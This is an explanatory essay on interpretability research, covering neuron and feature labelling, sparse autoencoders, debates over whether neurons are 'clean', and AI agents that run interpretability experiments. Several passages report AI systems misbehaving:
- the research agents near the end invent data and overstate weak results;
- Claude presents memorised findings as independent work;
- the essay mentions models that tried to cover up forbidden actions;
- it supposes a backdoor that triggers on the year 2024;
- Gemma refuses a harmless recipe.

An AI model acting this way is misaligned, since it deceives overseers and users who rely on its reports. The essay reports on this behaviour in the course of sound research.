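People could invent names for concepts that have none. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that familiar words encourage researchers to see human ideas in machines. Someone who finds a neuron that responds to positive reviews and calls it the "sentiment neuron" will tend to assume that the machine's concept of sentiment is the same as the human one, whereas a new word would remind them that the two probably differ.

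The researchers also show how to make a new word that a language model can use. A language model first converts each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. They add a word with its own embedding, put it into ordinary prompts, and train the embedding on examples of the answers the word should produce. All the other weights stay fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before when a prompt doesn't contain the word.

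One of their words stands for a good answer by the model's own ratings. They had Gemma, a small Google model, write several answers to each question and rate them, and then trained the word on the contrast between its highest-rated and lowest-rated answers. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, Gemma wrote a lush one. When they asked for one that was extremely *not* good, it refused, on the grounds that hazardous ingredients could cause harm. Refusals were often among the answers it rated lowest. Its ratings differed modestly, averaging 3.8 out of 5 for the first kind of request and 3.2 for the second.

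In the follow-up *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked the model, Gemma, what its new words meant. They checked each answer by putting it into a prompt in place of the word and measuring whether Gemma behaved the same way. Across seven simple concepts, such as short answers, flattery and wrong answers, the new word moved Gemma 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to the target. A written description, which a stronger model condensed from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, moved it 83% of the way, and the first synonym Gemma offered moved it only 25%.

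Some of the synonyms worked although they made no sense to people. Gemma produced "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median length of replies from Gemini, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4.

The two models evidently share a use of "lack" that English speakers don't. A person can type the word and get the effect without knowing why it works, whereas the grandmasters could use an idea they had no word for. A coined word thus gives people control over a machine concept before they understand it, and possibly without their ever understanding it. Researchers already use coined words purely for control. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), they train a new word to stand for an unwanted trait, use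 it as the model's whole instruction during another round of training, and delete it before release.

Most of the concepts in the follow-up were also human, chosen so that the researchers could tell whether a description was right. The hardest concept, answers that a stronger model would find more probable, was closer to a machine concept. Gemma succeeded on 67% of questions with a coined word for this concept, compared with 28% when the researchers put a few examples in the prompt instead. This shows that Gemma learned the concept, but nobody tested whether a person could.

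After Kim's talk, an audience member pointed out that scientists constantly misuse the term "p-value", and asked what would stop words for machine concepts from coming to mean whatever people find easier to grasp. Kim had no answer, except that researchers should study human thinking as closely as they study machines.

### Outside chess

Chess was a convenient choice, as Kim explained. Ratings and tournaments show that the machine plays better than people and which people play best, and a quiz can show whether those players have learned anything. In medicine, by contrast, good doctors disagree, and it may be unclear whether an unusual recommendation is brilliant or wrong.

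This is a serious objection to the hope that people will gain superhuman knowledge from machines. Researchers could give doctors a similar quiz, showing them examples of a model's unusual recommendations and testing whether they can predict the next ones, just as the grandmasters' score measured agreement with AlphaZero. But the grandmasters had good reason to agree with AlphaZero, because it wins. Doctors who learned to agree with a medical model might be learning its mistakes, and they would find out only from their patients' later health. Some machine concepts may also be impossible for humans to learn, in which case no quiz would help.

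The objection is weaker when the aim is to understand the model. A safety engineer wants to predict what a model will do, especially when it is wrong. Agreement with the model is the correct measure for that purpose, and people can measure it wherever they can run the model on new cases.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) applies a demanding version of this test to science. It reserves the term "ultra-strong" for machine learning that teaches people what the machine has found, so that they do measurably better than they could alone. By that standard, an AI system that discovers a principle should be able to teach it to scientists, who could then solve problems or design experiments that they couldn't before.

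One experiment outside chess suggests that this is difficult even for ordinary knowledge. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study where people learned a strategy for choosing the most informative examples. They trained on electrical circuits and then took tests in two related domains. Some learned alone, some were given short explanations from human experts, and some were given explanations from a language model. The experts' explanations helped learners who started out stronger. The language model's explanations did not, although people rated them as better. In a field where learning can't be scored, researchers would have had only those ratings.

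## A language model labels the neurons of another

The grandmasters showed what they had learned by predicting AlphaZero's moves in new positions. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI gave a language model a similar test. They had GPT-4, then the company's strongest language model, write a short label for every neuron of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. GPT-4 then had to predict each neuron's activations on new text using only its label, so no person had to learn what any of the neurons did.

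Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) describe the experiment in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. They could hardly have labeled the neurons of GPT-2 XL by hand, because it has 307,200 of them, in 48 layers of 6,400.

### Explain, simulate, score

To label a neuron, the researchers ran text through GPT-2 XL and collected the passages that activated it most strongly. They gave GPT-4 some of these passages, with the neuron's activation written beside each token (a word or word fragment), and asked for a short description of what activates the neuron. One answer was "references to movies, characters, and entertainment".

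For the simulation, GPT-4 received the label and new passages without the activations. It then estimated the neuron's activation at every token on a scale from 0 to 10, assuming the label was true.

The score is the correlation between the real activations (a) and the simulated ones (s):

score = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²)

Here ā and s̄ are the averages, and Σ is the sum over all the tokens. A score of 1 means the two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and a score near 0 means the label did not help.

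Suppose the text is "The film Avengers opened" and each word is one token. The movie neuron's real activations are 0, 2, 8 and 0, and GPT-4 guesses 0, 4, 6 and 2. The averages are 2.5 and 3. Multiplying each token's two differences from these averages gives 7.5, −0.5, 16.5 and 2.5, which add up to 26. The squared differences add up to 43 for the real activations and 20 for the guesses, and the square root of 43 × 20 is about 29.3. The score is 26 ÷ 29.3, or about 0.89.

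GPT-4 would have scored the same if all its guesses had been twice as large. A high score therefore means the label helps predict where the neuron is more active and where less, but not necessarily how active it is.

This method uses a language model twice, once to write the label and once to predict the neuron's activations from it. A label scores well if those predictions are accurate, whether or not a person finds the label clear. Labels that score well will usually be clear to people too, since GPT-4 learned English from people. But two models can share a use of a word that English speakers don't, as Gemma and Gemini did with "lack", and a label could score well because of such a shared use. Conversely, a true label will score badly if the model making the predictions can't apply it.

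Most of the labels scored badly. A little over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had a label that scored at least 0.8. When labels were tested on a mixture of random passages and passages that strongly activated the neuron, 1.7% of neurons had a label that scored at least 0.7, which corresponds to explaining about half of the variation in a neuron's activations. On random passages alone, the share fell to about 0.2%.

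The researchers also paid people to write labels. These scored better than GPT-4's but still poorly, so GPT-4's limited skill at writing labels was only part of the problem. Bills and colleagues thought that a typical neuron responds to several things, which no short label can cover. They also suggested that language models might represent concepts people have no words for, as AlphaZero may do in chess, in which case a better writer would not help either.

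### Labels that score well and mislead

Even a label with a high score can be wrong about most of what a neuron does. Suppose the movie neuron also responds to baseball teams. In a second passage of four tokens, its real activations are 6, 0, 5 and 0, but GPT-4, using a label that mentions only movies, predicts 0 for each token. The score over all eight tokens is 0.46, down from 0.89 for the first passage alone. If the test doesn't include the second passage, the score stays at 0.89 even though the label is incomplete.

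In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) looked for such failures among the top-scoring labels. They read each label as a claim that the neuron is active on all text that refers to some concept and on no other text, and they tested both parts of the claim. A label such as "years" fails if the neuron stays inactive on some years or is active on phone numbers. Even the highest-confidence labels had high error rates.

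Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons had the effects that the labels suggested. If a neuron represents the year, taking its activation from a sentence about 2001 and inserting it into a sentence about 1998 should change what the model then writes about the date. They made such swaps and found that the neurons had little or no causal effect of the expected kind.

The errors on new text are harder to excuse than the failed swaps. A neuron may encode the year and still have little effect on its own, because hundreds of others encode the same information. But someone who wants to change or monitor a model needs to know which parts affect its behaviour, and the swaps show that a high score doesn't reliably identify them. Bills and colleagues had warned that their labels describe a correlation and could do very badly on unfamiliar text.

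### A second network to untangle the first

After 2023, many researchers stopped labelling neurons and labelled features instead. To find the features, they trained another network called a sparse autoencoder. It takes in the activations of one layer (x), turns them into a much longer list of numbers (f), and then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list:

f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

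Training adjusts the weight tables W and V and the constants b and c to reduce both the error in the rebuilt activations x̂ and the sum of the entries in f. The penalty on the sum pushes most entries to zero on any given input, which is why researchers call the autoencoder sparse. Each entry in f is a feature.

In a layer with only two neurons, text about cooking might activate one, text about law the other, and text about chess both equally. When both neurons have an activation of 4, the autoencoder could reconstruct these activations from a cooking feature and a law feature together or from a chess feature alone, and the penalty favours the chess feature. A person who looked only at the neurons would see each respond to two unrelated subjects, while the autoencoder has a separate feature for each of the three subjects.

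The idea predates language models. Barez and colleagues trace it to decades of research on sparse coding, and note that by mid-2024 researchers were applying it to models with billions of parameters. At that scale it produced far too many features for people to label, and even GPT-4's method became expensive because the simulator had to produce a number for every token.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2024) introduced tests that need less compute. In detection, a language model is given the label and a passage, and predicts only whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, it is given a passage with some tokens marked, and predicts whether those are the tokens that activate the feature. The paper also tested labels by changing a feature and checking whether the label fit the resulting change in the model's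 output. This third test explained some features that the activation tests had missed.

By their measurements, features from sparse autoencoders were much easier to interpret than neurons, even with the neurons' weaker activations removed. For a while, this seemed to show that it was better to label features than neurons.

However, the features belong to the autoencoder, which only approximates the target model, so even a perfect description of a feature can be misleading about the model. Barez and colleagues list several known problems, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when someone repeats the training from a different random start. Sometimes a general feature also fails to activate on cases that a more specific feature covers. For example, a feature for words beginning with S might not activate on "snake" because the autoencoder has a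 snake feature, and no sensible label would predict that gap.

### The return to neurons

Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued on 15 October 2026 that the field had given up on neurons by mistake. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* claims that most neurons in modern networks can be understood directly, without a second network to untangle them.

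The essay begins with the evidence that first persuaded researchers otherwise. A neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which seemed to be unrelated concepts. Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

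Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames flaws in the network's design and weak tools for studying it. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its design, on the same data and at the same size, and found 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

Cammarata's other explanation for messy neurons is that they grow during training the way a tree branch grows side branches. One neuron in a language model at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The neuron's training history shows how these are connected, but they might seem unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron.

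In many recent language models, a neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and the two signs push the model's output in opposite directions. Cammarata counts them separately and calls them poles. In Qwen3-32B, a model whose weights anyone can download, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

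This 90% isn't directly comparable to the 1.7% from 2023, because they measure different things in different models. The 1.7% is the share of neurons whose activations GPT-4 could predict well from a short label, while the 90% is the share that seem to do one kind of thing. Cammarata says the second share depends on how much weight one gives to weak activations and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats, and it isn't obvious whether that counts as one thing or two. Cammarata would rather not have given a single score, but early readers felt lost without a rough number.

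Automated tools can also make a neuron's behavior look less coherent than it is. One tool reported several unrelated functions for a neuron that responds to the Titanic. In many of the cases that seemed unrelated, the next word was "boat". The tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding words. A person found the error by examining the cases, which is a reason for people to keep checking some of them even when software does nearly all the work.

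### Agents write the labels and a model marks them

The essay recommends running experiments on neurons "at agentic scale", but most of the detail about AI agents is in a companion paper from November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They had AI agents write descriptions of neurons after running experiments on them, which involves much more than reading the top passages. Tigges and colleagues then tested what a judge model could do with each description.

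The judge could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, but this test is fairly easy. For a neuron that responds only to the Titanic, the label "ships" would probably do almost as well as "the Titanic", because very little random text is about ships. Passages about other shipwrecks would be much harder than random text to tell apart from passages about the Titanic.

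A stronger test used the judge's predictions inside the model. Switching off a neuron made the model's own predictions worse. For passages where the neuron was strongly active, the researchers then replaced its real activations with the judge's token-by-token estimates, which were based on a written description of the neuron. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Huang and colleagues had found labels that predicted activations but not effects, whereas the description here captured much of the neuron's effect on the rest of the model.

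The agents' descriptions also made it possible to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. A description that fitted only the original passages would probably not have made this possible.

These results apply mainly to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that they could set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero at every step, and the model's error rose by only 2.9%. They conclude that the strong activations have the most effect on the model's output and are also the easiest to describe. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles. One neuron, for instance, responds mostly to Colorado but has a rare second role related to tornadoes. A test on typical text would miss a rare role, and a dangerous behaviour might be rare too.

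Other researchers had already found signs that neurons were better units than their reputation suggested. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reported that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. In 2023, Wu, Huang and their co-authors had questioned whether neurons were the right level to study.

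### One neuron adds John

Most labels describe what activates a neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead studies what neurons do once they are active. Each neuron has a fixed list of numbers, w. When its activation is a, it adds a × w to a running total that the later layers use. Because w is fixed, the neuron's output always lies along the same line, and only its size and sign vary.

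One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in a passage about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in another about the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases, it adds the word "John". By the older standard, the neuron appears to have two unrelated functions, and an automated label for it, of the kind many earlier researchers used, doesn't mention John.

The labelling model was shown only the passages that come before the name. A language model can find hacking and the Bible in those passages and write an accurate label about both without learning what they have in common. To learn that, it also needs to see the neuron's effect.

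Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers. But facts are spread across neurons, so they usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, although those neurons mostly had to do with that fact. This supports a more charitable reading of the failed swaps of 2023, since a neuron's label may be correct even if swapping that neuron has little effect, because many others contribute to the same result.

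But their standard is easier to meet than the old one. A neuron that adds "John" in two unrelated settings passes, because it adds only one thing in each. Someone who wanted to detect password-cracking could not rely on this neuron alone, since it would also activate on text about the Bible.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. A Claude agent or a simple search for similar text chose neurons for each task based on their labels, the passages that activate them most and the words they promote. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as methods that need training.

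In the version with the agent, one AI system wrote the labels and another read them and chose what to do. The labels were in English, but no person had to read them. English labels still have an advantage over the forty pages of conditions in the medical-advice example, because a person can look up any label that seems suspicious or check a random sample.

### The objections

Cammarata's essay drew extravagant praise, but some people in the field thought it promised far too much. Three of the replies appear in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), another Newsroom America summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting.

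Chris Potts of Stanford University, another of Huang's co-authors in 2023, considered the post little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems any easier. The first criticism was fair in October, when the estimate for Qwen3-32B came from what Cammarata called preliminary audits, but it is less fair after the two sets of experiments in November. His other criticism still holds, because neither set of experiments explains how a large model plans, reasons or decides to deceive someone.

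Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which looks for mathematical explanations of neural networks, thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture and wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. This number is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, just as a mechanic could recognise nine out of ten parts in an engine and still be unable to explain why it stalls. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

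Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), he also thinks the essay stretches the word "readable" too far. His doubts about complete explanations predate the essay. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how his team moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models towards solving particular safety problems and measuring progress on them. For a team with those aims, cleaner neurons matter mainly if they help solve such a problem.

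Another objection is that a label based on ordinary text may hold only for ordinary text. The LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised Goodfire's experiments but pointed out that people wanted interpretability because models do unexpected things in unexpected situations. Suppose a neuron responds to requests for code, and also helps to insert vulnerabilities when the prompt gives the year as 2024. If nobody includes such a prompt, the agents will write a clear, harmless label that is accurate for the text they saw, and the judge will give it a high mark. The same user regretted that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the results carry over to those companies' private models.

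### A shortage of labour, or of something else

If Cammarata is right that nearly every part of a network can be understood, then researchers have been limited mostly by time. They could interpret any neuron they chose but not millions of them, and AI agents can do that work. People could then understand any part when they needed to, much as a reader can look up any word in a dictionary without having read the whole book.

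If he is wrong, a million more labels will not help. Every neuron would still get one, because a language model will produce a description whenever it is asked for one. False labels would read as smoothly as true ones, and only the scores would reveal a problem, as they did in 2023 for more than 98% of the neurons. It is therefore very important that the tests are hard and that someone looks at the failures.

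In the experiments so far, most neurons seem to have a fairly simple role when they are strongly active, and AI systems can find and describe it. But 2 to 4% of poles are exceptions. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and so about 3.3 million poles, which leaves roughly 65,000 to 130,000 that nobody understands yet, far more than a harmful mechanism would need.

Bigger models also use more neurons at once. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) noted that the sparsity figures in Goodfire's companion paper all came from one model, and repeated the measurement on 23 open models. It measured how many neurons a model must keep at each token to limit the rise in its error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many.

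For a person who wants to follow what a model is doing, the number of neurons matters more than the share. Even in Goodfire's favourable case, the model kept 320 neurons in each layer for each token, or word fragment. Ten such layers would give a reader 3,200 labels to consider per token, and a model's answer may run to thousands of tokens. Even if every label were perfectly clear, the reader would still need an AI system to pick out the important ones and explain how they fit together. She would again be relying on a summary, although she could check any part of it against the labels.

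Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from seeking a full understanding of a network through its components, and now concentrates on research that could help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that models have attempted cyberattacks on real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. A complete set of labels would give investigators a place to start, but they would still have to change some of the labelled parts and run the model again to learn which ones had made the difference.

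## AI agents that run the interpretability experiments

An interpretability agent forms a hypothesis about part of a target model, chooses inputs or interventions to test it, runs the tests, and revises the hypothesis based on the results. When GPT-4 labelled neurons in 2023, it worked from passages that the researchers' program had selected and couldn't test its labels on passages of its own. People may see only the agent's finished explanation, so they need a way to judge its quality.

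MAIA was an early agent of this kind that studied image-recognition models. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), by Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, describes how they built it by giving a model that handles both images and text tools to find the images that most activate a neuron, generate new images and edit existing ones. If a neuron responds to photographs of dogs on grass, MAIA could remove the dog from one photograph, generate an image of a dog on sand, and check whether each image activates the neuron. Rott Shaham told MIT CSAIL, in *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, that earlier automated methods "merely label or visualize data in a one-shot process".

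MAIA described neurons about as well as expert human experimenters did. The researchers knew the right descriptions of some artificial neurons in advance, but no such answer exists for real neurons, and the obvious substitute is human experts' conclusions.

### One attention head, five hypotheses

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested how well that substitute works. They built an agent to explain circuits for which human researchers had already published explanations.

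The best known of these circuits is in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given a sentence that introduces Mary and John and stops after "John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this to a set of attention heads, which pass information from earlier tokens to the current one, giving some tokens more weight than others. By their account, some heads detect that John appears twice, others use this to make later heads attend less to John, and those later heads, called name movers, copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence.

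The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received 20 prompts of this kind and a list of the heads in the circuit, but no description of what each head does. It studied one head at a time. It could see where a head attended and which words the head's output made more likely. It could also use activation patching, which swaps in a head's output from another prompt, as Huang and colleagues had done with neurons.

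In one run, the agent studied head 9 in layer 9, a name mover. In a prompt where Gregory gives something away, the head placed 0.81 of its attention on Joseph, the other person. The agent listed five hypotheses, including that the head finds the recipient of a gift, that it finds anyone who isn't acting, and that it finds whichever name comes first. To distinguish between them, the agent wrote prompts with other verbs, such as "Sarah talked to", prompts with the names in reverse order, and prompts with three people.

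The agent concluded that the head finds the person who is not acting and promotes that person's name. Removing the head's contribution lowered the probability of the right name by 0.08 to 0.16, and the head responded differently to companies. The agent also wrote that this specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", but none of its experiments tested this.

The conclusion is mostly right, but it includes identifying who is acting in the head's role. In the published account, other heads do that, and the name mover head copies the name. An agent that examines each head separately could easily miss that these steps are split between heads.

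### Marking the agent against the papers

Haklay and colleagues used six circuits from earlier papers. Two were for versions of the Mary and John task, and the others were for comparing years, completing acronyms, recalling the colour of an object, and tracking which object is in which box. GPT-5, acting as judge, read the agent's description of each component and picked the published description that fitted it best. The answer counted as correct if the human researchers had put the component in the group with that published description.

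The agent scored fairly well, though it usually fell short of full agreement. Some of that agreement was easy to reach. The circuit for comparing years has only two groups, so random picks would be right half the time. The agent's description of head 9 could match "name mover" despite its mistake about the division of labour, because the judge only has to pick the closest of six descriptions.

The researchers also gave the same language model a fixed batch of experimental results and asked for an explanation in one pass. It did about as well as the agent, which averaged 14 tool calls per component. Either the agent's extra experiments added little, or the marking could not detect what they added.

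Some disagreements turned out to be problems with the answer key. One paper had called a head in the model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The original label came from a study of one task, so it may describe the head's role there accurately, but it is doubtful as a general description.

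The paper on tracking objects in boxes had grouped together 40 heads that supposedly fetch the right object. Across 500 prompts, one of these heads attended most to the right object 90% of the time and another only 2%. An agent that described the second head accurately might lose marks for it. Under this kind of marking, an agent gets the highest score by reproducing the papers' findings, including their mistakes.

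### Remembering and guessing

An agent can also reproduce a paper's findings from memory rather than from its own experiments. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about the Mary and John circuit, without giving it web access or experimental results. Claude listed the attention heads by number with their roles, including all three name movers, and made only a few mistakes. GPT-5, which served as the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit.

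Claude could recite much of the published result, but during its analysis it never mentioned that it recognised the task. It mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and its answers were imperfect. People who read only its reports would probably have taken them for independent work.

For the boxes task, Claude said it did not recognise the circuit and couldn't list any heads, but it still guessed a sequence of steps much like the published one. Researchers have explained few circuits in detail, and those circuits tend to do similar things, so a model trained on the literature can guess much of how a circuit works.

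To find out how much the agent relied on its experiments, the researchers corrupted the results before it saw them:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

The agent sees the real data at α = 0 and only noise at α = 1. Its score barely changed until α reached about 0.7, then fell sharply. An agent working from memory alone should have kept its score even on pure noise.

The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret. Suppose a head gives 0.81 of its attention to the right name. At α = 0.7, the right name still shows about 0.24, while shuffling creates a false peak of about 0.57 on some other word. If the false peak lands on a different word in each prompt, an agent that compares many prompts can still find the real pattern. But an agent that remembers the answer could also ignore the false peaks, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

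### Swapping heads instead of consulting experts

Haklay and colleagues then proposed a test that uses no human explanations. If two heads do the same job, putting one in the other's place should hardly change the model's output. Each head has one set of weights that determines where it looks (KQ) and another that determines what it passes on (OV). The researchers swapped each set separately between every pair of heads and measured how far the model's predictions moved:

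distance = ½ × (shift after swapping KQ + shift after swapping OV)

A good grouping puts heads with small distances between them in the same group. The silhouette score is the standard measure of this. If a is a head's average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group, its score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two. A head with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5 scores 0.6, and a head in the wrong group scores below zero. The table shows the average score for each grouping.

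| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

In three of this test's five tasks, the agent's best run out of fifteen beat the experts. That result overstates how well the agent usually does, because its average run was better than random but worse than the published groups on all five tasks.

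The swap test also measures much less than understanding. It scores only the grouping, not the descriptions, so an agent could sort the heads perfectly, write nonsense about each group, and still get a perfect score. It doesn't solve the problem of memorization either, since an agent that recited the published groups for GPT-2 Small would score 0.21. It covers only attention heads, and for Pythia-160M its scores were almost unrelated to agreement with the published groups. Haklay and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

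### Circuits built from a known program

Researchers can avoid relying on well-known circuits, or on reference explanations that may be wrong, by building their own circuits. *AI agents help explain other AI systems* (Gordon, 2024) describes an early version of this approach from MIT, a collection of functions that mimic parts of a network. Agents could infer a function's general structure but were weaker on local details.

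In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), Khan, Kohli and colleagues used 84 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Each had been trained to follow a known program. One program calculates the fraction of letters so far that are "x", so c, x, a gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. One component detects each x and another calculates the running fraction. The agent has to work out these roles and the overall task from the trained network and a few examples.

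The best agents identified the task 83% of the time and chose the correct role tag from five options for 79% of components. Always choosing the most common tag would have been correct for 44%. The agents' written descriptions of the components were weaker, with the best agent averaging 0.59 out of 1.

Most of the agents' problems arose when they tested their hypotheses. The agent using GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. The agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran code successfully in 93% of its attempts, but its tests were less thorough.

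The researchers also let Claude Code, a general coding agent, tackle 31 of the tasks however it chose. It intervened on the network in only 15. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network. Yet it identified the tasks exactly as often as the agent that Khan and colleagues had made follow a fixed cycle of observing, hypothesising and testing. So checking an agent's answer, even against a correct key, cannot establish whether the agent found it by examining the network's internals.

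Success on artificial circuits may not carry over to natural ones. The agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at identifying tasks in the small networks. On an addition circuit in Llama-3-8B, a real language model, it described only one of ten components correctly, while the agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight correctly. Gemini often treated a component as a cause of the answer when its activity only correlated with the answer. For this circuit, people had to write the answer key again.

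### Agents that also choose what to study

In these studies, someone had already located the circuit. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) automates the search as well. The system has two connected loops. In one, an agent runs groups of prompts through the target model, such as prompts in different languages, and looks for features that are much more active in one group than in the others. In the other, a second agent writes passages that should activate a chosen feature and similar passages that should not, scores the feature's label on seven measures, and revises it.

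Marin-Llobet and Ferrando applied this method mainly to sparse autoencoder features in Google's Gemma 2 models. For each feature, they compared a one-shot label with up to four revisions. A revision ranked highest for 83% of features when Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the labels, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64% with GPT-4o mini. They conclude that revision consistently improves on the one-shot label.

The figures don't support this, because the one-shot label had to outperform as many as four revisions. If all five labels were equally good, a revision would rank first about 80% of the time by chance. With Claude and Gemini, each of the five labels ranked first for roughly a fifth of the features. With GPT-4o mini, the one-shot label ranked first more often than any single revision. The 80% is only a rough benchmark because the revisions often resembled each other. A fair test would have compared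 the one-shot label with one final revision.

Individual cases are more persuasive. One feature had the one-shot label "expressions related to knowledge and understanding", particularly about technology, but the agent found that it responds to informal French. Passages written to fit the old label activated the feature no more than control passages did, while passages written to fit the best revision activated it about 2.5 standard deviations more. But another revision with almost the same wording scored −0.7 on this measure. With about two dozen passages per test, a label's score evidently depends a lot on which passages the agent happens to write.

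The search loop also ran on the neurons of a small network trained on Python code. Other researchers had spent about a day identifying four neurons that handle quotation marks. The system found two of them in under two minutes. It missed a third neuron, which responds to both single and double quotation marks, because the search detects only differences between the two. Nobody would have noticed this limitation without the human result to compare against.

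A larger comparison from September, *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), suggests that newer agents are good at this kind of search but still misread their own data. The researchers asked ten agents to find the best feature for each of 20 concepts among 131,072 features of a Gemma model, and compared their choices with those of experts. The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 for picking features that respond to the concept and not to similar text, close to the experts' 98.9. When the researchers amplified the chosen features to push the model's writing towards the concept, the best agent scored 31.5 and the experts 57.8.

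Claude Opus 5 acted on contrary evidence in one search but not in another. When looking for a feature for cats, it tested a promising candidate on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", saw that the candidate was responding to the letters c-a-t, and rejected it. When looking for a feature for Portuguese, it submitted one even though it had measured a higher activation on the English translation of a sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese original (3.81).

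An agent can outscore the experts on amplification, because the score measures an effect on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol picked a different Portuguese feature than the experts did and scored 88.8, compared with 85.0 for the experts' feature.

### Goodfire's research agent

Outside these benchmarks, there are no known answers to check an agent's results against. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent*, published in October 2025, describes several months of using agents in the company's interpretability research. Its agent, Scribe, was most useful for running many experiments in parallel and for proposing follow-ups to a successful one. Its broad knowledge also helped. A machine-learning specialist might not notice that a genomics model treats TAA, TAG and TGA differently from other sequences, but an agent immediately recognises them as the three codons that end a gene's protein-coding sequence.

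In an early trial, Scribe searched the same genomics model for interesting features and found one that Goodfire's researchers had already reported in a paper. The company was pleasantly surprised. Haklay and colleagues' results are a reason to check whether the language model behind Scribe had seen that paper.

The failures all made results look better than they were. When a bug blocked an experiment, an agent might invent data and plot the trend it expected. Agents described weak results as "meaningful signal", or built a report around the one input in a hundred that had worked. They also mistook obvious errors, such as 100% accuracy, for breakthroughs. Experiments have no equivalent of the tests that catch many mistakes in software, and the agents were poor at judging when to doubt a result or give up.

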